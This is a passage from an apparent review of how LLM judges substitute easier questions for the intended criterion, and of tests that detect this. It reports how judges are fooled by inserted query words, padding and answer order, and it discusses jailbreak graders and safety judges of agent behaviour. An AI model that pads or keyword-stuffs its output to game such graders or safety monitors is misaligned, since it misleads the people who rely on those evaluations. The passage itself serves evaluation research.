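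*QEDBENCH* (2026), which audits LLM judges on university-level proofs, reports that standard LLM judging correlates poorly with expert judgment. Part of this disagreement may come from the criterion. One of the paper's rubrics accepts an unstated step if a specialist would find it trivial. The five graders of Erdős Problem 1051 were divided over whether to accept such steps, and this rubric settles that question before grading begins.

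### Query words and relevant documents

Researchers compare search engines by running them on a fixed set of queries and checking how highly each one ranks the relevant documents. Someone first has to label the documents, which is slow and expensive, and LLMs can do it for much less. Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft reported that LLM labels for web search were "more accurate than any third-party labeler, including staff". *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) quotes this claim and argues against the practice, partly on the grounds that a judging model needs more information than the systems it evaluates, such as the human judgments for the test queries. Without that information, the evaluation only compares each search engine with the judging model.

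Soboroff's objection would apply even to a judge that read every document carefully. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs do. Nine LLMs labelled 4,222 passages for 129 queries, which assessors at the US standards agency NIST had already rated from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The larger models mostly agreed with the assessors about as well as people had agreed with each other in earlier research.

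However, GPT-4 erred mostly by calling irrelevant passages relevant. With a basic prompt, it called 53% of the passages relevant, while the assessors had judged 33% relevant. It was right about 92% of the passages it called irrelevant but only 56% of those it called relevant. The passages it wrongly called relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 69% for those it correctly rejected.

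Word overlap could be a side effect of something else, such as a shared topic, so Alaofi and colleagues built passages without any topic. They drew 100 words at random from a collection of English texts and inserted the query once. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 called about 26% of these passages (roughly 14 of 53) perfectly relevant. It made fewer such errors with two more detailed prompts, and the newer GPT-4o largely avoided them. Higher agreement with the assessors was only loosely associated with fewer of these errors. The basic prompt, for example, did well on agreement but led to many more of them.

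Search systems often retrieve a passage for a test collection because it shares words with the query, so many of the irrelevant passages in the pool will contain those words. A grader that checks for shared words instead of relevance will wrongly accept these passages, which are the ones a labeller most needs to reject.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated words from meaning more cleanly. They added one sentence to the start of passages that both the assessors and the model had labelled irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version answers the question without using its words, stating that these orange cyprinids get bigger throughout their lives. A second mentions "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of words grouped together, and a third repeats the query.

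Of the four models, all small and open, Gemma gave most passages the top label once they contained the query, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly robust. The sentence with the bare words raised Gemma's labels about as much as the real answer did, but Qwen's labels mostly stayed at 0. With the real answer, most models gave a 1 or a 2 and rarely a 3, which Yu and colleagues take as a failure to recognise relevance without matching words. That seems too harsh for the 2s. On the usual scale, 2 covers an answer hidden among extraneous information, which fairly describes one sentence with the answer in front of an irrelevant passage. A label of 1 is a real mistake, because it means the passage doesn't answer the query.

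The models' confidence wouldn't have helped separate right labels from wrong ones. When Yu and colleagues had the models label passages as relevant or not relevant, the models gave their labels an average probability of over 95%, whether the labels were right or wrong.

### Long answers and better answers

When a grader compares two chatbot answers, the criterion is often just "which is better?", and the grader can end up judging length instead. Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded items before the originals. Of the three judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer over 90% of the time, and GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time.

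Padding also affected leaderboards. AlpacaEval ranks models by how often an LLM judge prefers their answers to those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues (2024) prompted the baseline model to be concise or verbose, and its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for length, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's preference from the systems being compared, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, and used it to calculate what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes.

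A longer answer may be better because it covers more, and a length correction can't tell useful length from padding. The corrected score estimates which model would win at equal length, which is worth knowing but doesn't establish which answer was better. Chen and colleagues found that surface features such as length also predict many human votes, so agreement with Chatbot Arena is an imperfect check too.

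More recent evidence suggests that judges still respond to length. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash shorten and expand passages, and kept only the versions that it confirmed had the same meaning. All four judges consistently gave shorter versions lower relevance labels. Expansion raised the labels of passages that had started low but sometimes lowered those of highly relevant ones. Some of the drop for shorter versions may be deserved, because a summary can lose a detail that the query asks for, and only Gemini checked for changes in meaning.

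Fluency and confidence mislead graders for a similar reason. Both are easy to see, but a model can write a smooth, assured answer whether or not it's right. The solvers that Petrov and colleagues tested almost always claimed to have solved the problem, even though most earned almost no points. Human contestants typically know whether they have succeeded. In medicine, Li and colleagues list a preference for longer responses and too much credit for fluent but weak reasoning among the known biases of LLM judges. They suggest controlling for length, randomising the order of the answers and hiding which model wrote them. Randomising the order and hiding the model won't stop a judge from rewarding fluency, though, because neither changes the text of the answer.

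### Compliance and dangerous help

Safety researchers who test whether a model will help with a harmful request need a grader to decide which responses are real failures. The easiest approach is to look for a refusal. The grader counts a response as harmful if it contains no phrase such as "I can't help with that", or if an LLM judge finds that the model went along with the request.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, showed that graders of this kind exaggerate the danger. A model may agree to help and then produce something vague, incoherent or false that nobody could use. Their own grader first asks whether the model refused. If it didn't, an LLM judge rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, and the grader combines the answers:

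score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2)/8

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A model that complies with an empty answer, rated 1 on both scales, scores 0, the same as a model that refuses. These scores matched human ratings of harm more closely than the earlier graders' scores did.

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) checks whether an AI agent carried out the steps of a harmful task, and it reports refusals separately. This separates whether the model was willing from whether it was able, which a single compliance rate mixes together.

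Even the improved question is easier to answer than the intended one. A judge without expert knowledge can tell whether instructions are specific and convincing, but not whether they would work. It might give a high score to a detailed answer with a fatal technical mistake, much as some judges gave points to invalid proofs. To find out whether the help is usable, researchers need to have experts check the content or run an uplift study, which compares how well people do on a safe stand-in task with and without the model. Both cost far more than running a judge on thousands of responses.

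### When the easier question is good enough

In all five cases, the grader can answer the easier question with less understanding of the work. It can ignore the design of a patch, the argument behind a number or the meaning of a passage. This does little harm as long as work that does well on the easier question also meets the criterion. That tends not to hold when the work has already been selected for doing well on the easier question, as when a search engine retrieves passages by their words or a developer trains a coding model to pass tests.

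Some easier questions are reliable for identifying failures but not successes. If a problem has a single correct answer, a solution that ends with a different one can't be valid. A complete refusal gives no dangerous help. GPT-4's "irrelevant" labels were right 92% of the time in the study by Alaofi and colleagues. A grader that answers the easier question can reject the clear failures and leave the rest to someone who can answer the intended question. Software tests can be used this way too if they check only what the issue asks for, and many teams already run tests before a maintainer reads the code. Length can't be used this way, because a short answer may be the best one.

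Answering the easier question may also be enough to compare whole systems. Yu and colleagues cite a finding by Upadhyay and colleagues that LLM labels could replace human ones for comparing search systems in a 2024 evaluation. ProofAutoGrader's high correlation is also a reason to trust it to rank models. Such rankings are most reliable when the grader's errors affect all the systems about equally, which may not happen, since o4-mini scores OpenAI's models too generously.

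## How substitution is detected

Agreement with experts can't reveal substitution by itself. In the 100-summary example, agreement was 85% both for a judge that scored only fluency and for a judge that made random mistakes about faithfulness. Using ten thousand summaries from the same mix would only make the estimate of agreement more precise.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) note in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that LLM judges may have overlapping training data and similar stylistic preferences, so a panel of them can agree for the same wrong reason.

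To test for substitution, researchers usually either edit the response or the criterion and check whether the verdict changes, or collect many verdicts and work out what predicts them.

### Flip tests

In a flip test, the evaluator takes a response that the grader has already marked and edits it to change only whether it meets the criterion. The grader then marks the edited version without seeing the original. If the grader is answering the intended question, its verdict reverses.

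For the 100 summaries, the evaluator would change a fact in each of the 75 faithful ones, for example from "40 patients" to "400 patients", and correct the false claims in the other 25. The edits don't affect fluency, so the fluency judge passes the same 80 summaries and fails the same 20. Since every correct verdict has flipped, the judge is now right about only 15 summaries. By contrast, the judge that makes random mistakes gets both versions right in 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, of the pairs, if its mistakes on the two versions are independent.

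The evaluator can also rewrite each summary to reverse its fluency and keep its facts:

| | Fluency judge | Faithfulness judge with random mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the truth | 85% | 85% |
| Correct reversals when only faithfulness changes | 0% | about 72% |
| Changed verdicts when only fluency changes | 100% | about 26% |

The 26% is noise, because this judge would change its verdict just as often if it graded the same summary twice.

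An evaluator needs both edits that should change the verdict and edits that shouldn't. A program that always returns "met" is stable under edits that shouldn't matter, while one that reverses its verdict after any edit passes every flip test. Chen and colleagues report the rates for the two kinds of edit separately, because averaging them would give both programs the same score.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a flip test with criteria from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which clinicians wrote case-specific rubrics. They sampled 500 conversations and took one criterion from each. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, graded the two separately. These are the results for the 493 usable pairs:

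| Verdicts on the pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed as they should | 186 | 37.7% |
| Reversed the wrong way | 88 | 17.8% |
| "Met" both times | 107 | 21.7% |
| "Unmet" both times | 112 | 22.7% |

Tossing a coin for each response would put about 25% in every row, so the judge did better than chance, but not by much.

A judge that answered an easier question, one with the same answer for both responses, would be expected to produce the unchanged verdicts. The wrong-way reversals fit that explanation less well. They suggest noise, or responses that lacked the property Mistral was meant to give them. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but accept that some may have been faulty. They also list a temperature of 1.0 for all model queries, which makes output vary between runs, and they don't report how often the judge changed its verdict on identical input. Because Mistral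 wrote two separate responses instead of editing one, the two could also differ in length, tone and much else. The 37.7% is good evidence that this judge was unreliable, but weak evidence that it substituted any particular question.

In a second experiment, Bagaria and colleagues had Mistral rewrite criteria from 1,000 conversations to mean the opposite, then had Qwen grade the same responses under both versions. Qwen reversed its verdict on 16.8% of the responses by one model, Gemma, and 32.2% of those by another, LLaMA. When it failed to reverse its verdict, it had nearly always returned "unmet" both times, which it did for 82.4% of Gemma's responses and 64.7% of LLaMA's.

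Some of those repeated verdicts may have been right. The opposite of "advises the user to seek care" could be "doesn't advise the user to seek care" or "advises the user not to seek care". A response that never mentions care fails the original criterion, and it also fails the opposite if Mistral wrote the second version. Weak models often leave out what a criterion asks for, so even a perfect judge might have returned "unmet" twice on many of these responses.

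Reversing the criterion also can't detect every substitution. If a developer asks the fluency judge whether each summary is unfaithful, the judge may answer yes for the clumsy summaries and no for the fluent ones. All 100 verdicts would then reverse, and the judge would pass the test without comparing any claim with its source.

### Flip tests on stronger judges

A model with 7 billion parameters is small by current standards. The closest test on a frontier judge seems to be in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026). They gave judges a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, asked whether the behaviour was safe or unsafe, and then changed the policy.

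Some changes kept the meaning, such as replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" or moving the exceptions to a section at the front. All three annotators had to agree that each of these rewrites was equivalent. Other changes made a strict policy lenient, for instance by replacing "any violation" with "clear and significant violations". To allow for noise, Weng and colleagues ran each original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which those verdicts differed.

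| Judge | Changes on identical reruns | Extra changes after equivalent rewrites | Changes from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |

Of the 516 verdicts that changed under the lenient policy, 515 went from unsafe to safe, as they should.

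Weng and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". The largest effect of any equivalent rewrite was 10.4 percentage points, from a change of sentence structure on Gemini 3 Flash, while the lenient policy changed at least 32% of every judge's verdicts. They also classify 31% of GPT-5.6 Sol's verdict changes as unreasonable because those changes occurred on clear cases after equivalent rewrites. But rewrites changed this judge's verdicts no more often than reruns did, so most of those changes were probably noise.

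The frontier judge therefore seems to follow the policy's meaning rather than its exact wording. The test never changed the agent's behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the judge assesses that behaviour or something easier to detect. There is also no correct rate to compare the 59% with, because a lenient policy should change the verdict only on cases that fall between the two standards. The study's main benchmark has human labels under both a strict and a lenient standard, and checking each changed verdict against those labels would be more informative than counting the changes.

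For edits to the work itself, Chen and colleagues provide better evidence than Bagaria and colleagues, because people decided which way each verdict should change. The seven judges they tested changed their verdicts on only about a third of the edits that stretched a scientific claim further beyond its evidence. The rate was 44.5% when the edit extended a finding to a new domain, but only 21.0% when it removed a hedge such as "may". All seven judges detected claims that had been made broader more often than claims that had been made more certain, by an average of 12.1 percentage points.

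A judge can also rate the new claim lower but still above the passing cut-off, in which case the verdict doesn't show the change. Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a graded score and applied the cut-off themselves, so they could compare the judges at the same level of stability.

Without human labels, Chen and colleagues would have blamed the judges for responding to real differences. Three annotators confirmed the intended change in 246 of 288 edits, but they also rejected many edits that were supposed to be harmless. The model writing the edits had padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", and in 67.4% of an early batch of 46, most annotators thought the padding changed how much the sentence claimed. A filter against such phrases reduced this to 10.9%. The annotators still couldn't agree on whether describing something more precisely changes a claim, so Chen and colleagues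 dropped all edits that changed length.

### Criterion families

A criterion family keeps the task and two candidate answers fixed and varies the criterion. Uyar, in *When Accuracy Hides Path Dependence*, uses four versions: the original, two paraphrases that should leave the winner unchanged, and one altered criterion under which the other answer should win. A judge passes the family only if it picks the right winner all four times.

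In the harder of Uyar's two tasks, the answers are two short biographies of the same person that differ in one fact. For Loretta Graziano Breuning, one biography states that she worked in happiness and the other that she worked in management. The original rubric gives more weight to happiness, and the altered one to management. The judge can't use accuracy to choose between them because both biographies are true.

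| Judge | Right under the original | Right under all four | After a right original: right under the altered criterion | After a right original: right under both paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.3% | 49.8% | 74.0% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% | 21.7% | 42.9% | 77.5% |

Any judge that makes mistakes will do worse on four questions than on one, so a large drop from the first column to the second is expected. If Qwen's mistakes were independent and equally common under each version, it would pass 0.783⁴, or about 38% of families, which is less than it actually passed. The last two columns are more informative, and they show that both judges did better when the wording changed than when the meaning did. After getting the original right, Llama switched to the other biography less than half the time.

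Uyar found much of the reason by swapping the order of the biographies. Llama's choice depended on the order in 94% of the comparisons. When a stricter prompt told it to follow the criterion, Llama chose whichever biography came first 99.4% of the time, and the share of families it passed fell to 13.2%. The same prompt raised Qwen's share to 67.0%. Llama was mostly answering the much easier question of which biography came first, and its 72.7% accuracy did not show this.

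Both judges passed more than 97% of families in the easier task, which was to pick the answer that matched an answer key. A good result on one criterion therefore doesn't carry over to a more demanding one.

Stronger models change their verdicts less often when a criterion is reworded, but they still sometimes do. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) compares pairs of criteria with the same meaning, one phrased positively and the other as a negation, on Korean support dialogues. Claude Opus 5.5 gave different verdicts on none of the pairs written in English and 3.5% of those written in Korean. GPT-5.6 Luna did so on 7.3% and 14.6%, respectively. A developer who tests only an English rubric may miss a problem that appears when the rubric is translated.

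### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

If a verdict depends on the response, it should be hard to predict without reading the response. Bagaria and colleagues tested this by training a text classifier on about 43,000 HealthBench criteria to predict Qwen's verdict from the criterion's text alone. They repeated this for responses from four models and tested the classifier on held-out criteria.

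The classifier's accuracy ranged from 83% to 90%, but always guessing the more common verdict would be right 78% to 89% of the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on "met" and on "unmet", is a fairer measure because always guessing the same verdict scores 50%. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%.

Predictable verdicts don't show that the judge is reacting to how a criterion is phrased, as Bagaria and colleagues worry it may be, because a perfect judge's verdicts could be equally predictable. Suppose half of the criteria are easy, such as "replies in the user's language", and 95% of responses meet them, while the other half are demanding, such as "gives the correct dose for a child", and 5% meet them. Anyone who can tell the two kinds apart can predict a perfect judge's verdicts 95% of the time without reading any responses. Verdicts on criteria that describe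 faults are also predictable, since most responses don't have any given fault and "unmet" is usually correct. This may be why words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in the criteria that Qwen marked unmet.

The paper acknowledges that differences in difficulty could explain the result, and presents its flip tests as a way to rule this out. A more direct control would be to train the same classifier on expert verdicts for the same responses. The predictability would come from the criteria if the classifier predicted the experts' verdicts as well as the judge's, but if it predicted the judge's much better, there would be good reason to suspect that the wording affects the judge.

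### Schematic adherence

When a judge scores several criteria and also gives an overall verdict, an evaluator can check whether the verdict follows from the scores. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call this schematic adherence. They studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries on which a judge compares each answer with one from a baseline model. Four judges scored the answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then overall. For each judge, Feuer and colleagues fitted a regression:

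oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + … + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ

Here oᵢ is the overall score in comparison i, fᵢⱼ is the score on criterion j, βⱼ is the weight that best fits the data, and εᵢ is the part of the overall score that the criteria don't explain. A second version of the regression adds squares and products of the criterion scores, to allow for effects such as style counting for more when the answer is correct. Schematic adherence is the R² of whichever version fits better, the share of the variation in overall scores that the criterion scores explain.

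| Judge | Unexplained variation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | about 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87% to 91% |

The unexplained part could come from an easier question that affects the overall verdict directly, but it could also be noise or a sensible change of weights. The judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion should matter in the domain. A judge that gave most weight to correctness for a mathematics question and to style for a poem would be following that instruction, and a single regression would fit its verdicts badly. This could plausibly account for much of GPT-4o-mini's 26%, but it seems unlikely to explain 90%.

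High schematic adherence doesn't rule out substitution. If a judge scored answers only by length, giving each answer the same score on all five criteria and overall, the regression would fit perfectly. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations mostly above 0.93 between supposedly distinct criteria. Schematic adherence can reveal an overall verdict that conflicts with the judge's own criterion scores, but it can't show that those scores are right.

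None of this was visible in the final leaderboard. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into Elo-style ratings, the kind used to rank chess players from wins and losses. The criterion scores explained over 99% of the variation in these ratings, but much less of the variation in the individual judgments.

### Attribute analysis

Schematic adherence may show that something outside the rubric affects a verdict, but not what it is. Attribute analysis looks for it by measuring many features of the responses. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 judges choose the better response in about 50,000 pairs. In separate prompts, the judges also compared the responses on 87 attributes such as clarity, specificity and correctness. Asking about each attribute in both orders took 182.7 million calls. The researchers then fitted a model for each judge:

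Pr(judge prefers A) ≈ σ(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here dₖ records which response the judge rated as having more of attribute k, and wₖ is that attribute's weight. The constant b accounts for any general leaning towards one side, and σ converts the total into a probability. The fitted models predicted about 82% of the judges' choices.

Judges often described the responses the same way but preferred different ones. For one pair about home workouts, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which response was better, though all 19 found the same one more specific. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. They differed more in how much weight they gave each attribute. Gemma-3-27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

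A developer who wants the more correct answer to win has reason to suspect that judge, but the weights don't prove substitution, because Cao and colleagues asked only for an overall preference and no rule determines how much empathy should count in one. They also warn that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. If detailed responses are usually correct as well, the model may assign weight to the wrong attribute. The attribute comparisons also come from the judge itself, so a judge that mistakes confidence for correctness may appear to give correctness a large weight. Where judges picked different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time but on factual accuracy only 64.2%, so the attribute comparisons are least reliable on one of the qualities that developers care about most.

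Attribute analysis is most useful for choosing which attribute to change in a flip test. If empathy has a large weight, the evaluator can edit some responses to change only their empathy and check whether the verdicts change.

### Test sets where the questions part

An evaluator who suspects that a grader is answering a particular easier question can build cases where that question and the intended one have different answers. The random passages containing a search query and the olympiad proofs with planted errors are examples.

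*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) includes a checklist test with 210 short answers to science questions, each with ten claims that the judge must look for. Where an answer lacks a claim, it often has a sentence that says something else about the same sub-topic. A judge that only checks whether the answer discusses the sub-topic would accept that sentence. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 10.4% of the missing claims and rejected only 0.1% of those present. This is consistent with a judge that sometimes accepts a related sentence, although the 10.4% also includes missing claims that had no related sentence in their place. The judge was wrong on only 4.72% of items overall, so its accuracy alone would have looked fine. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer could start with those.

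It's easy to build such a set badly. RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing judges, was designed to remove length as a clue by ensuring that the better answer was no longer than the worse one. Chen and colleagues found that always choosing the shorter answer was right on 59.7% of pairs. In a balanced set, the better answer would be longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half. An evaluator can check the balance by grading the pairs on the easier question alone, which should do no better than chance.

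Human review can uncover substitutions that nobody suspected. Reviewers can't read everything, so they usually start with cases where the judge disagrees with an expert or another judge, but this misses errors that all the judges share. In the study by Ba and colleagues, the majority vote of 17 judges differed from the reference verdict on 34% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena. The study developed a risk score from three signals: how uncertain the panel is, how far each judge departs from what the other judges' verdicts would predict, and how much the verdicts change after edits such as swapping the answers. In the half of the comparisons with the lowest risk scores, 19.5% of the verdicts still differed from the reference, compared with 22.2% for the best simpler method. Some of those references may be poor. Even so, reviewers should also read a random sample of verdicts on which every judge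 agreed.

Asking one judge many times doesn't solve this either, because majority voting averages out random mistakes but can't correct a mistake repeated in every vote. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a benchmark study of rubric checking, reports that majority voting gave consistent but diminishing gains.

### A judge's written reasons

Many judge prompts, including Zhang and colleagues' default prompt, require an explanation before the verdict. The explanation can reveal how the judge interprets a criterion. If a judge passes the chest-pain reply "because it suggests seeing a doctor next week", the developer can see that the judge's interpretation of "seek care" doesn't include urgency. Reviewers can also check whether the explanation describes the response accurately.

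A judge's explanation is much weaker evidence about what else affected its verdict. Chen and colleagues cite experiments in which judges followed cues planted in a response's metadata and never acknowledged them. The fluency judge could write "every claim is supported by the source" under each summary it passes, and so might a careful judge. A judge may also reach the same verdict as a clinician for reasons the clinician would reject.

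Even if the judge has to explain its reasoning first, it may reach the explanation by the same shortcut, and the verdict may then depend on that explanation. An evaluator can test a stated reason with another flip. If the judge writes that a summary passes because its figures match the source, the evaluator changes a figure so that it no longer matches. If the new version passes with the same explanation, the verdict didn't depend on whether the figures matched.

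### Why consistency can mislead

Consistency statistics are popular because they don't require expert labels. The simplest one measures how often a judge repeats its verdict on the same input. A judge that grades a summary's fluency instead of the intended criterion would score extremely well on this measure, because the summary's fluency doesn't change between runs.

Other statistics come from educational testing, where they describe exams. Zhu examined one called KR-20, which measures whether responses that meet one item on a checklist tend to meet the others. For K items with an average correlation of ρ between them, it is approximately

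Kρ/(1 + (K − 1)ρ).

KR-20 mostly reflected the test material in Zhu's data, rather than the judge's reliability. It was 0.5223 on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 on the answer key, which contains no errors. Both values are low because Zhu built the answers so that the ten items had an average correlation of only 0.098, which gives a KR-20 of about 0.52 even for a perfect grader. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

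Substitution can even raise the statistic. If a judge marks every item by how fluent the answer is, its ten verdicts on each answer are identical. The correlation and KR-20 are then both 1, far higher than a perfect judge would score. Feuer and colleagues compare judges partly by a related statistic, Cronbach's alpha. Zhu objects that alpha doesn't necessarily rank judges by accuracy, because errors that cluster within a response can raise it. Zhu recommends also computing any such statistic on expert verdicts and reporting the two values together. Zhu's study used one judge, but the argument is based on how the statistic works, so it would apply to any other judge.

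### The order of the tests

An evaluator should begin with the cheap tests, partly because the later results are hard to interpret without them:

1. Grade the same inputs several times to measure noise. Without this baseline, equivalent rewrites would have seemed to change about 8% of GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts in the study by Weng and colleagues, though most of that was noise.
2. Paraphrase the criterion, alter its meaning, and swap the order of any paired answers. If the order decides the verdict, as it did for Llama, there is little point in going further with that judge.
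3. List the easier questions that the judge might be answering. Attribute analysis can suggest some, as can schematic adherence if the judge scores several criteria, and simple rules such as "choose the longer answer" are worth trying as predictors.
4. Run flip tests on the responses, changing the intended property and each suspected feature separately. People who know the subject should confirm that every edit does what it is supposed to do.
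5. Have experts grade a balanced set on which the questions part, then a sample of real cases that includes verdicts nobody has disputed.

The flip tests show whether a judge substitutes an easier question, but the sample of real cases is needed to estimate how often this produces a wrong verdict in use.

Even an evaluator with very little time should edit about 30 responses by hand. The fluency judge would reverse none of its 30 verdicts, while the judge that makes random mistakes would correctly reverse about 22.

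## How machine graders differ from human adjudicators

Most tests for substitution need a person, either to confirm that an edit changed the right thing or to give the reference verdict. That person can also misread a criterion, and a second expert may disagree with the first. A machine grader's disagreement with one expert is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often another expert would also disagree. Many studies don't report this human baseline, and in those that do, it is often lower than one might expect.

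### Marks pulled towards the middle

British universities mark essays out of 100 and sort the marks into degree bands, from First down to Fail. In 2026, a research project led from the University of Cambridge compared LLM marks with official ones on 761 psychology essays, which 125 students at three universities had written for real assessments. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* gives these results for a weighted average of the marks from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash:

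| University | Essays | Same band as official mark | Average difference in marks | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 172 | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

The researchers had already tried 27 prompts per model and kept the best. They don't report how closely two people would have agreed on the same essays, but they note that human markers often agree only moderately. They consider the Cambridge kappa close to what two humans would reach, and the other two kappas lower than that.

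The models gave nearly every essay a middling mark. On average, essays that a human had marked at 75 got several points less, and those marked at 50 got several points more. Some of this would also happen with a second human examiner, because an essay with a very high mark has often had a generous examiner. If two examiners' marks averaged 62 and had a correlation of 0.6, an essay that got 75 from the first would get about 70 from the second. The spread of the marks is better evidence that the models differ from human examiners. A second examiner's marks should be about as spread out as the first's, but the models' marks had between 47% and 82% of the human spread.

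A marker who is unsure about an essay can keep the average error small by giving a mark near the middle. That caution makes sense in forecasting, but in degree marking it denies a First to a student whose essay deserves one.

The effect was much stronger in a study of 50 first-year bioscience essays. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark each essay on seven criteria. Depending on the model and prompt, the average overall mark was between 3.6 below and 7.3 above the human average of 66.1. On single essays, though, overall marks ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above, and marks on the organisation criterion ranged from 37 below to 40 above. Errors on the separate criteria partly cancelled out in the overall mark.

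Kay and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts the LLMs would give about 66 to an essay a human marked at 50, and about 67 to one a human marked at 80. They conclude that the LLMs may broadly recognise better and weaker essays, but this seems generous when a 30-mark gap between human marks shrinks to about one mark. Each essay had only one human marker, so luck explains some of the difference. It could explain all of it only if one human's mark were almost useless for predicting another's. Showing the LLMs human marks, with or without the marker's feedback, usually helped only a little.

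In the psychology essays, the models also gave higher marks for length, a wide vocabulary, complex sentences and connecting words. The effects were small, but official marks barely depended on any of these features. The models may therefore have been judging, in part, whether an essay sounds accomplished. This can't explain most of the disagreement, because vocabulary, the strongest of the features, had only a small-to-medium effect.

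Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three LLMs on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates sit a multiple-choice test and then have two hours to write a judgment. All three LLMs got satisfactory scores on the test, but the examining committee failed all of them on the written judgment. An LLM judge's assessments often diverged from the committee's. The LLMs' faults included incorrect citations of legal provisions and weak argument, which a marker has to notice even when the text is fluent. A grader that rewards writing that resembles a judgment could easily miss both. But the study covered only one exam and three models, and no second committee marked the papers, so we don't know how far two committees would have diverged.

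### Conventions that the rubric leaves out

An LLM judge often has only the wording of a criterion. Human markers usually know more about it because they have seen earlier work, discussed examples and learned what their colleagues give top marks for.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested three inexpensive LLM judges on essays by learners of English, graded on scales with ordered levels. The judges matched the human label on 14% to 30% of verdicts, while a human rater matched the average of the other raters on 51.4%. Human labels were at level 4 or 5 in 36.3% of cases, but no judge used those levels more than 4.2% of the time. Different readings of the level labels may explain these results. On the grammar scale, for example, level 5 was labeled "native-like". An experienced rater might give it to an excellent learner, while a judge that applies the phrase literally might almost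 never use it.

The paper treats missing conventions as a tentative explanation, because it didn't test whether adding them to the rubric would help. One result doesn't fit this explanation well. Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text, received the same wording and matched the human label on 51.0% of verdicts, about as often as the raters matched each other. It may have learned similar conventions from its training data, most of which came from a large collection of existing tasks, but the paper doesn't explain the result.

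Kay and colleagues suspect something similar in their bioscience rubric. Adjacent levels in such rubrics often differ by a single word, such as "good", "excellent" or "outstanding", and experienced markers sense intuitively where one level ends and the next begins. That sense varies between markers, judging by the 51.4% among essay raters, but it still narrows the range of readings in a way the written words alone don't.

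### Agreeing for different reasons

Two graders can give the same verdict after noticing different things. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on chatbot answers to patients' questions. The criterion was completeness, and they defined an answer as incomplete if an omission could lead the patient to an unsafe decision or delay necessary care.

In one example, a clinician and an LLM judge both marked an answer to a pregnant user's question about lifting weights as incomplete. Comparing only their verdicts would count this as agreement, but their reasons differed. The clinician marked it down because it didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, and the LLM judge because it didn't explain when to stop exercising or mention conditions such as preeclampsia that would make lifting unsafe.

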